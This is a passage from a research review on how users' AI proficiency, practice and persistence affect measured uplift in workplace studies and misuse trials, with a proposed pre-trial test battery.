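The 25% speedup came from a single developer, and critics treated it as a sign of what practised users could achieve. After publication, a second developer reported that he had recorded his earlier experience wrongly and had more than 100 hours of it. He had been slower with AI. According to a footnote in the paper's revised version, including him moves the estimate for the most experienced group to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to support either side.

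The other comparisons are imprecise too. To test whether Cursor experience mattered, METR used a model of this form:

log T = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × X + β₃ × (AI × X) + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI on the task, and X equals 1 if the developer had used Cursor before. The interaction coefficient, β₃, measures how AI's effect on task time differed for developers with earlier experience. The interval around the main result implies a standard error of about 0.08 on this scale. The standard error would be about 0.16 for a comparison of AI's effect between two equal halves of the tasks. Even if the measured difference were zero, earlier experience could have cut the time taken with AI by as much as 27% or raised it by as much as 36%.

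METR's evidence counts against rapid improvement in the first few dozen hours, but it does not rule out a large benefit from practice. The researchers also judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as they did themselves, and found no sign that the group was below average.

The developers clearly lacked skill at judging when AI would waste their time. They could always work without it, so someone with that skill would have had little reason to become slower. Before the trial they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Some may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. But their estimates show that many did not realize AI was slowing them down, so they had not learned when to avoid it despite hours of use.

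After the slowdown in METR's first study, the ten original developers who returned for the second appeared to complete tasks in 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Practice may have contributed to the change, but the tools had also improved, and more developers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. Because the models and the users both changed between the studies, comparing the results cannot show how much each contributed.

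The people and tasks in the study had also changed. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI for half their work. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

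Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. This would increase their measured uplift even if they were no better with AI than before. The same could happen in a misuse trial if participants in the control arm normally rely on chatbots and are out of practice at searching the web.

### When access comes with training

Researchers could settle part of the argument about practice by giving a model to two groups and training only one of them to use it. Many trials instead train everyone who gets the model.

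In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial of BCG consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience. The treatment group got ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group got 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, which the researchers designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

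| Task | Advantage of the arm with ChatGPT and training |
|---|---|
| Coding | 49 percentage points |
| Statistics | 20 percentage points |
| Prediction | 17 percentage points |

These figures combine the benefit of having ChatGPT with the benefit of being taught to use it. The 49-point gain on the coding task might consist of 45 points from ChatGPT alone and 4 from training, or 20 and 29. Only a third arm with ChatGPT but no training could separate the two effects. The combined figure is still the useful one for a company that plans to give its staff both ChatGPT and training.

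*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* reports a sample of 573 consultants, but also mentions 986 participants and 487 who submitted work for scoring. If ChatGPT affected who submitted work, as it did among the German apprentices, the people scored in the two arms may not have been comparable. For instance, the control arm may have lost more of its weakest consultants, in which case the true gains were larger than reported.

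Other experiments also combine access to AI with training in how to use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which only the group with an AI assistant received a brief tutorial on it. Active Site instead trained all participants before randomization, so the difference between its groups reflects access alone.

The earlier BCG experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated access from training by giving some consultants GPT-4 alone and others GPT-4 with an overview of prompting. According to the 2023 working paper, the overview seemed to hurt performance on the task that GPT-4 handled badly. About 84% of the control group reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received the overview. A short course may encourage people to rely on a model without teaching them when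 to doubt it.

Wiles and colleagues found a similar result in their trial. After the tasks, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were more overconfident about its abilities than the control group and worse at guessing which problems it could solve. Training can thus improve one part of AI proficiency, such as prompting, while leaving the ability to check answers unchanged or weaker.

### What carries over to misuse trials

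Workplace studies are a poor guide to how much uplift a misuse trial will find, partly because their participants usually know the work. METR's developers were experts on their own code, so their slowdown is weak evidence that a novice in a laboratory would be slowed down too. The apprentices and the BCG consultants who attempted data science are closer to that novice because they were working beyond their training. But they could do everything on a computer, while a person growing cells has to carry out the model's advice by hand and may not discover a mistake for days.

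Control arms also differ in what they can use. The apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet access because the researchers wanted to match the conditions of their examinations. The measured gain from ChatGPT therefore includes any benefit the apprentices could have got from a search engine. Most misuse trials exclude that benefit by giving the control arm internet access.

Employers and schools have also selected the people in these studies. Every BCG consultant had at least a bachelor's degree, and METR recruited partly through its own professional networks. Such groups probably contain few people who struggle with computers or have never tried a chatbot. If so, their AI proficiency varies less than the general public's, and a study may find little effect of proficiency because its participants are so alike. Attackers, by contrast, select themselves through motive and persistence, and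 nobody can recruit a representative sample of them.

The length of a study matters because participants can learn to use a model better or give up on it. The apprentices had 20 minutes for each task and METR's tasks took about two hours on average, whereas Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks. A 20-minute task mainly tests the skill people already have, because it leaves little time for them to improve or for the model to fail so often that they abandon it. An attacker with months to spare could improve or abandon the model.

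Workplace incentives also differ from an attacker's. METR paid developers by the hour, so they lost no pay if AI made them slower. An employee may also settle for work that is good enough, while an attacker needs the whole plan to succeed. Ordinary office tasks rarely trigger a model's safeguards, so these studies provide almost no evidence about skill at getting past refusals, which affected many participants in RAND's cyber trial.

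Some lessons depend less on the setting. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, so safety researchers should not use participants' own impressions to measure uplift. The apprentices' results suggest that a misuse trial should ask participants about their practical ability with AI as well as their knowledge of how it works. They also suggest counting blank answers as failures, since a model may help people partly by making them more likely to try.

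It is less certain whether people keep the gains once they lose access. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that consultants who had used ChatGPT were better at technical questions without it afterwards, and they compare the model to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is on. If misuse works the same way, a developer could remove most of an attacker's advantage by closing their account, unless the attacker had downloaded the model. But the consultants had used ChatGPT for only a few hours. Brosch and colleagues point out that the customer-support agents, who had worked with their assistant for much longer, kept their higher productivity during outages.

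## Practice and persistence: usage records and experiments

Most workplace experiments end before participants have had much practice. AI companies keep records of conversations over many months, which can show whether long-time users get more from a model than newcomers. These records cover far more people than any trial, but nobody randomly assigned those people to start early or to keep using the model.

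### Long-standing and new users of Claude

Anthropic publishes a regular Economic Index on how people use its Claude models. The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), sampled about a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| Comparison | Long-standing users' advantage in success rate |
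|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow task | About 3 points |
| Same task, also controlling for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The second row compares long-standing users only with newcomers who asked for the same thing, such as a company's financial analysis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the gap as a 10% higher success rate, which is a relative figure, not ten percentage points.

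Claude itself judged success by reading each transcript and deciding whether it had completed the task. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had introduced this measure two months earlier in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, after comparing it with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts. They consider it accurate in direction but not exact.

A judge that sees only the conversation can easily miss a skilled user's advantage, because catching a wrong answer leaves a record of a problem, whereas the transcript may look like a success if the user accepts the answer. The judge could also exaggerate the advantage, because it is easier to tell whether a model has fulfilled a clear request than a vague one.

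### Learning or selection

Anthropic suggests that people may learn how to get what they want from Claude by using it, but acknowledges that the gap could have other causes.

One is that dissatisfied people leave. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, so newcomers average 70%. Nobody improves, but after six months 70% of the first group and only 30% of the second are still using the model. If everyone who remains has the same number of conversations, their average success rate is:

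(0.7 × 80) + (0.3 × 60) = 74%

This produces a four-point gap without any learning, and that gap is as large as the one Anthropic found with full controls. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that the effect grows the longer people have used Claude. Dropout could also produce that pattern, since less successful users keep leaving over time.

Early adopters may also have been more capable from the start. Many were probably programmers or other technical users, while a rise in sign-ups around February 2026 brought in more casual users. Controlling for country and type of use does not fully account for differences in ability between these groups.

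Differences in tasks explain part of the raw gap, which shrank from 5 points to 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. Some differences probably remain, because two requests for financial analysis can differ greatly in difficulty. If long-standing users bring harder versions of the same task, the adjusted gap understates their advantage.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can rule out dropout and differences between early and late adopters by comparing each person's later conversations with their own earlier ones. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new, and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days.

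Individual users changed very little. The share of conversations in which the user completed a task rose by 0% to 2%, and messages became 6% to 10% more complex. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes, and heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because people who joined later had different habits.

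This is good evidence that selection can create the appearance of learning, but weaker evidence that people did not learn. An AI model labelled each conversation as complete or incomplete, and when two people labelled a sample by hand, they agreed only 62% of the time. In a separate set of public chat logs, many conversations that the model marked incomplete had no real task, such as when the user only said hello. Copilot's users also asked mostly for simple facts, and skill probably matters less for those than for a long laboratory problem.

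People may form habits so early that months of use indicate little about their skill. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 people phrased the opening requests of about 140,000 chatbot sessions. Phrasing settled within a handful of sessions, and wording people used early was 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. Zhu and colleagues therefore object to treating two "six-month users" as equally experienced. They also found that people experimented again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a new model may change habits that practice alone does not. However, they measured wording rather than results, and some people may have kept a phrase because it worked.

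Experienced users also work differently in different products. In Anthropic's chat records, long-standing users go back and forth with the model more and hand over whole tasks less often. In Claude Code, experienced users give the model more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A researcher who treated either habit as a general sign of skill would misjudge users of the other product.

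Experiments can test practice more directly. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on a 45-minute prompting lesson with guided practice. The lesson helped people solve less than one additional problem on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.056). Some of that gain may have come from familiarity with the test's format, which only the group that took the lesson had practised.

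The Copilot records suggest that six months of casual use would not produce the large improvement that one interviewee in Paskov et al. expected from six months of learning about AI. An attacker who deliberately practises on one difficult problem might improve far more, but none of these records separates out people who practise that way.

### Defining and counting persistence

Researchers can observe persistence with a model as a rate:

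persistence = failed attempts followed by another attempt with the model ÷ all failed attempts

A failed attempt here is a wrong answer, a refusal or advice that did not work, provided the participant knows it failed and still has time to continue. In the PCR exercise, each blank lane a participant gets after following the model's advice would count as a failed attempt.

A simple count of messages gives a very different picture, as four imaginary participants show.

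| What happened | Messages | Failed attempts | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer works and the participant stops | 1 | 0 | Unknown |
| The first answer works and the participant asks nine more questions out of interest | 10 | 0 | Unknown |
| Nine answers fail and the tenth works | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Two answers fail and the participant gives up | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The two people who sent ten messages had opposite experiences with the model. The person who gave up sent twice as many messages as the one who succeeded immediately.

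Two Anthropic analyses interpret repeated messages differently. The *AI Fluency Index* (2026) treats refining an answer over several messages as a sign of skill. In 9,830 conversations, people who did this showed twice as many of the other behaviours that Anthropic associates with fluency, such as questioning the model's reasoning. But longer conversations give people more chances to show any behaviour, which could explain some of the difference. By contrast, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts retries as evidence that a session went wrong.

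Message counts also depend on the task and the product. In Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, conversations about the work of better-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about lower-paid ones. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt.

People who keep trying may well do better, but usage records don't establish this. Appel and colleagues found a success rate of 67% in chats, where users can correct the model, and 49% in requests that developers' software sent to Claude, which the researchers could analyse only as single exchanges. They suggest that back-and-forth may explain part of the gap, but chat users and developers also brought different tasks.

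In Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as novices at the task gave up 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Giving up meant failing without producing any code. The ratings were of domain skill. Claude based them on the same transcripts, partly on whether the user corrected the model or the model corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

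### Giving up after AI help ends

Using a model may change how readily people give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect pay, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try. But people may also skip a problem because they have no idea how to solve it.

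In the first experiment, the treatment group solved 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get a correct answer by typing a single word. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions. Each session lasted at most about 15 minutes.

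| Final three problems, without AI | Solved: earlier AI help | Solved: no AI help | Skipped: earlier AI help | Skipped: no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more often is less consistent. The first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the treatment group, where weak participants could pass with the assistant's help. The remaining treatment group therefore probably included more people who struggled with fractions than the remaining control group.

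The second experiment fixed this by excluding people based on a test given before the AI help began. The difference in skipping then shrank to about 3 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.24). The result is compatible with anything from about 2 points less skipping after AI help to 6 points more.

The third experiment also tested participants beforehand and found a clear difference in skipping (P = 0.008). The difference remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group. But the analysis included only 168 people and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. A modest effect on persistence is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

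How people used the assistant may affect their persistence. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The groups skipped problems at similar rates on the initial test, but those problems were so easy that hardly anyone skipped them, so the test could not have revealed much difference in persistence.

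AI help doesn't always reduce effort while it is available. In the first experiment, people with the assistant skipped fewer problems than the control group until they lost access to it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that access to AI changed the time students spent learning by less than half a minute, in a session of about 33 minutes, and made the work more enjoyable.

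### What this means for uplift trials

Liu and colleagues measured participants' persistence without the model after brief use of it. They did not test whether people keep prompting a model that gives wrong answers, the kind of persistence that is part of AI proficiency. Their assistant had the correct solutions, so participants had little reason to ask twice. The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts, because the unaided problems followed immediately.

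In most uplift trials, the treatment group keeps the model until the end, so Liu and colleagues' result does not imply that uplift estimates are too low. The result is more relevant to trials in which the same people work both with and without AI, in turn, as METR's developers and some of Scale AI's novices did. If people try less hard after losing the model, their unaided results will be worse than those of people who never had it, and the estimated uplift will be too high. It is unknown whether this happens between tasks hours or days apart.

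The experiments do give a reason to treat persistence as partly a result of access to AI. If researchers measured persistence at the end of a trial, they might classify some people in the treatment arm as quitters only because those people had used the model. Persistence would then be a post-treatment variable. Persistence with the model during the trial is also one, because it depends partly on how often the model fails.

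To use persistence as a participant trait, researchers need to measure it under the same conditions for everyone before assigning participants to groups. They could set a short practice problem on which the model's first few answers are wrong, then record who tries again and whether they add new information or just repeat the request. The problem has to be hard enough that some people give up. It should also be one that the model can eventually help them solve, because otherwise the test would reward people for continuing when it made sense to stop.

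## Measuring AI proficiency: questionnaires, knowledge tests and performance tests

A practice problem on which the model first gives wrong answers would measure persistence, which is only one part of AI proficiency. To measure the rest before a trial, researchers can ask participants how much they use AI, have them rate their own ability, test what they know, or watch them work with a model. Asking is much quicker than testing, but people's reports of their own skill are often only weakly related to their performance.

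### Reported use

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, includes a typical question about how often a person uses AI chatbots for any purpose, with six possible answers from "Never" to "Multiple times a day". The answer shows how many chances someone has had to learn, but not necessarily what they learned.

In that study, 43% of the 121 participants chose the top answer and 87% used chatbots at least a few times a week, so the question could not distinguish between most of them. Answers to questions about particular uses varied more. For work or study tasks, 22% chose the top answer and 17% chose "never".

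Researchers can't calculate internal consistency for a single question, but they can compare people's answers with their records. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their chatbot use and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. People may be better at reporting how often they use something than what they use it for. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), 74% of TikTok users reported a frequency that roughly matched their logs, although the correlation between reported and logged use was low to moderate.

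There is little evidence that frequent use predicts better results with a model. Anthropic's long-standing users succeeded more often than newcomers, but this could be because less successful users stopped using the model. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve a Connect Four puzzle with an AI assistant and then a similar one without it. Those who used generative AI more than a few times a week tended to do worse on the second puzzle. This result is exploratory and concerns work without AI, so frequent users may still have benefited more from the assistant on the first puzzle.

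### Self-ratings

Self-rating scales ask people how much they agree with statements about their ability. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers in Taiwan statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The final 13-statement scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. Alpha usually falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when people respond to a scale's statements consistently. A high alpha shows that the statements measure something in common, but that could be confidence rather than skill.

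The same teachers took a multiple-choice test of AI literacy. Correlations between parts of the self-rating scale and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so even the strongest accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other comparisons of self-ratings with test scores, covering about 2,765 adults, and found a correlation of 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale, and one carried 77% of the weight. The pooled figure may therefore not hold for other scales, but it is consistent with the weak correlations among the teachers.

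Self-ratings have also been poor predictors of how well people perform with a model. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) studied students working with a chatbot and found that those who rated themselves as more skilled with ChatGPT did slightly worse, though chance could explain this. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings predicted neither how well they managed their use of AI on a science task nor their final performance.

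Questions about specific habits may work better. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about how people verify AI answers and reflect on their use of AI. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Similarly, the German apprentices who gained more from ChatGPT were identified mainly by the questions about using AI effectively.

Experience with AI can also raise people's confidence faster than their skill. Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier AI-literacy training separately, and found a group that mildly overestimated its ability only among those with training. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four. A self-rating scale may therefore place some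 overconfident users among the most proficient.

Subtracting test scores from self-ratings can be a misleading way to measure overconfidence. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of Canadian adults' skills, avoids this method because a higher test score automatically makes the difference smaller. Even if self-ratings and test scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the difference will have a correlation of −0.71 with the test score, so the least skilled people will look the most overconfident.

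### Knowledge tests

Jin and colleagues developed GLAT, a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In one question, an AI tool has summarized a research paper as linking screen time to shorter attention spans in children. The test-taker must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check the original paper, or get a second summary from another AI tool. Among 355 university students, the test had an alpha of 0.80.

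To see whether GLAT predicts performance, Jin and colleagues had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpret charts, first alone and then with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher with the chatbot (P = 0.04), after controlling for their score without it, their skill at reading charts and their self-rated skill with ChatGPT. Skill at reading charts predicted performance more strongly (0.32 standard deviations). This is some of the best evidence for any quick measure of AI proficiency, but it comes from one small study.

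GLAT is most precise for people with somewhat below-average AI literacy, so it would be poor at distinguishing good users from very good ones. Zhang and colleagues also object that some of its questions depend on technical terms such as "tokenization", which people don't need to know to use a chatbot well.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced AICOS, a 51-question test for adults. According to Verí, its 12-question short form has an alpha of 0.71 and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, who had a median score of 8. Scores on the short form correlate at 0.59 with scores on another knowledge test. This shows that the two tests measure similar knowledge, but not that people with that knowledge get better results from a model.

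Questions that require people to apply their knowledge may predict performance better than questions about facts. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which US Navy and Marine trainees had to work out what had gone wrong with an AI system or how to fix it, whereas the more general tests in the same programme mostly checked recall and understanding. Scores on the scenario test correlated well with results in a competition. But even a good scenario question only tests whether people recognize the right action in a list, and during a trial they have to think of it themselves.

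### Performance on a standard task

Researchers can observe some of these skills directly by giving everyone the same task. Li and colleagues used a two-minute task to screen participants for their game experiments. Participants read about Julie, who posts cooking videos, works four days a week and wants to publish a cookbook. They then wrote one prompt asking an AI agent for a three-year plan. Three language models scored each prompt from 1 to 4. A vague request that omitted most of Julie's situation scored 1, a complete brief scored 3, and a complete brief that was also deliberately structured or told the AI to check its own work scored 4.

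On 34 prompts from an earlier version of the task, the average of the three models' scores correlated at 0.83 with a researcher's scores. That figure measures agreement about the quality of a given prompt, and does not show whether people would get similar scores on a different task or on another day. Li and colleagues used the test only as an entry requirement, so it is also unknown whether people who write better prompts for Julie gain more from a model. The test covers only prompting, because participants never see an answer they could check or follow up.

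A longer test could give participants a live model, but the model might then do all the work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing such a test, call this problem the AI floor. It is the pass rate that someone could achieve by an effortless method such as pasting in the task and submitting the reply. If the floor is c, then at the item's own level of difficulty, the share of information it still gives about the person is:

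(1 − c) ÷ (1 + c)

An item with a floor of 50% gives only a third as much information, so a test needs three times as many items. Peh and colleagues recommend measuring the floor by running the effortless methods on the exact model that participants will use. If the model alone fails all 29 of 29 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the floor is below 10%. Peh and colleagues also found that a current model could overcome many familiar ways of making a task hard.

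A checking task needs true statements as well as errors. A participant who distrusts everything will catch every mistake but also reject correct answers, which the novices in Scale AI's biology trial needed. Peh and colleagues therefore count both the errors that people correct and the true statements they wrongly change.

Researchers have less control over how the model behaves. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports that conversations with several independent AI teammates gave too little evidence to assess a person's skills, so the team had a single model steer the conversation towards situations that would reveal them. Peh and colleagues, however, want to leave the model unscripted because participants need to handle the errors it actually makes. A trial could use a scripted model to measure persistence and an unscripted one to measure everything else.

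### Separating skill with AI from ability without it

A person who does well on a task with a model may simply be good at the task. To separate the two, researchers can have each person do some tasks alone and similar tasks with the model. They can then analyse the results with an item-response model, a statistical model that separates people's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A simple version has two equations:

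log-odds of success alone = θ − b

log-odds of success with the AI model = θ + m + a − b

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so 0 means a 50% chance and higher values mean a better one. The symbols are:

- θ is the person's solo ability.
- b is the difficulty of the task.
- m is the AI model's contribution when a person of average AI proficiency uses it.
- a is the personal AI-use term, which is positive for people who get more than average from the model, negative for those who get less, and zero on average.

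Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)). For example, three people might have the same solo ability (θ = 0) and attempt a task of difficulty b = 1 with a model that contributes m = 1.

| Personal AI-use term (a) | Success alone | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 27% | 34% | 7 points |
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 0.65 | 27% | 66% | 39 points |

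These three people would score the same on a test taken without AI, although one gains more than five times as much from AI as another. Their uplift also depends on the task. On a very easy task (b = −3), all three would succeed about 95% of the time alone, and the same AI-use terms would raise that rate by only about 1 to 4 percentage points.

The estimate of 0.65 comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which used a more elaborate model of this kind to analyse data on 667 people. Each person answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics or moral reasoning, first three alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. People got 55.5% right alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

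A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.34. The correlation was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79, among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was measured more precisely. Even at the top of that interval, solo ability would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

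Some of that variation could come from people's willingness to copy the model's answers. To test this, Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability with AI twice, once from questions the model could solve alone and once from questions it could not. The two estimates correlated at 0.80, so people who did well on the questions where copying would work also tended to do well on the others.

The results also show that the simple equations are wrong to assume that solo ability helps as much with AI as without it. Riedl and Weidmann found that one unit of solo ability added 1 to the log-odds when people worked alone but only 0.46 when they worked with AI. Under the simple equations, a person with θ = 2 would on average seem to have an AI-use term of about −1.1, because 0.46 × 2 is 1.08 less than 2. Strong solo performers would look like poor AI users only because they had less to gain. Replacing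 θ with 0.46θ in the second equation fixes this for these questions and models, but a trial with different tasks would have to estimate its own figure.

Three solo questions are far too few to rank individuals by ability. The typical uncertainty in one person's estimated solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation of ability across participants (0.85), and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users. Peh and colleagues point out that studies like this one do not screen their questions by testing the AI alone on them. Someone who copied every answer from GPT-4o would have got about 71% right.

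Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score how well each prompt took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher scores performed better with AI, but not clearly better alone. Because these scores come from prompts written during the task, they would be post-treatment variables in an uplift trial. To avoid this, researchers could score prompts from a practice task completed before participants are assigned to groups.

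### What measurement error costs

Every one of these measures contains some error, which makes AI proficiency look less important than it is. Suppose uplift rises in a straight line with skill:

uplift = α + β × skill

Here α is the uplift for someone whose skill is zero on the chosen scale, and β is the extra uplift from each additional unit of skill. Researchers see only a measured score, which is skill plus random error. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in skill. If researchers use the score in place of skill, the slope they find is, on average:

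apparent β = reliability × β

If each unit of skill adds 10 percentage points of uplift and the scale has a reliability of 0.6, each unit of measured skill appears to add 6 points. High scores partly reflect luck, so someone who scores one unit above average is, on average, only 0.6 units above average in skill and gains 6 points more than the average person.

Researchers often report effects per standard deviation of the measured score instead. Random error also increases that standard deviation, so the effect shrinks less, to √0.6 or about 77% of its true size. The trial would still need about 1.7 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting it. Dividing the apparent effect by the reliability corrects the estimate on average but widens its confidence interval by the same factor.

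Adding more questions of the same quality reduces the error. A test k times as long as one with reliability r has a reliability of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the length of a scale with a reliability of 0.6 raises its reliability to 0.75. Performance tests need lengthening most because, as Peh and colleagues note, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. If a single task has a reliability of 0.3, a test of four such tasks has a reliability of about 0.63.

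Making a scale longer does not help if it measures the wrong thing. If the teachers' self-ratings mostly measure confidence, the estimated effect of skill could be close to zero, even though their alpha of 0.89 would suggest that a 10-point effect should appear as almost 9 points. Dividing the estimate by 0.89 would not recover the true effect.

### Overlap with reasoning and reading

People who reason and read well have an advantage on almost any test of AI proficiency because they understand the questions faster and may write clearer prompts. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how people's English affects what they get from language models, found that grammatical mistakes in prompts made little difference to the surface quality of the replies. But less organized prompts with a narrower vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses.

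A trial could find that people with high proficiency scores gain more from a model when the real cause is their general reasoning ability. To check this, researchers need to measure reasoning separately and estimate how uplift varies with both reasoning and AI proficiency. In Active Site's trial, people who did better on a reasoning test succeeded more often at cell culture in both arms. Controlling only for that general advantage would not show whether reasoning also changes how much a model helps.

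Test designers can reduce the overlap with domain skill more easily. Peh and colleagues put every fact a task requires into its materials, so candidates do not need to know the job. Reading those materials still takes time and skill, which is a reason to keep them short and avoid penalizing slow readers.

### How the tests age

Better models and new features can make a test's answers wrong. One GLAT question asks whether a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. It is meant to test whether people know that a model's training data ends at a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a well-informed user could reasonably give an answer that would once have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues ask which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied. People who have only used chat apps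 without that setting may never have needed to know this.

Other questions become too easy. When students tried out GLAT in 2024, about nine in ten answered its two easiest questions correctly, and Jin and colleagues expected the test to need updating as people learned more about AI.

Performance tests can go out of date even faster. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test, because the new model may solve tasks that the old one failed. Small changes to a task can also alter how the model responds, even when they make no difference to people. If a trial recruits over several months, researchers should use the same model throughout so that early and late participants take the same test.

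The skills worth testing also change when participants use agents. Verí looked for a validated test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent. Supervision includes limiting the agent's permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits the facts and checking that it did what it reported. No tool in the review covered all of these skills. A trial that gives participants agents could therefore measure their prompting well and still miss much of what separates good users from poor ones.

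### A one-hour battery

Verí proposes a set of workplace tests that separately measure knowledge, checking, reliance on AI and control of agents, but nobody has yet tested the full set. An uplift trial could give participants a shorter battery, like the one below, before assigning them to groups. The times are rough estimates.

| Part | What participants do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Report how often they use AI for each of five kinds of task | 2 |
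| Knowledge | Answer 20 multiple-choice questions, updated for current models | 15 |
| Solo ability | Solve ten short reasoning and reading problems alone | 12 |
| Ability with AI | Solve ten similar problems with a fixed model that cannot solve them alone | 15 |
| Checking | Correct an AI-written page containing both errors and true statements | 8 |
| Persistence | Work on a problem for which the model's first answers are wrong | 8 |

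The solo problems also provide the separate measure of reasoning. Researchers should first test the battery on a few dozen people, mainly to find problems that nearly everyone passes or fails. Ten problems in each condition may be enough to study how uplift varies across a whole trial, but they would rank individuals only roughly.

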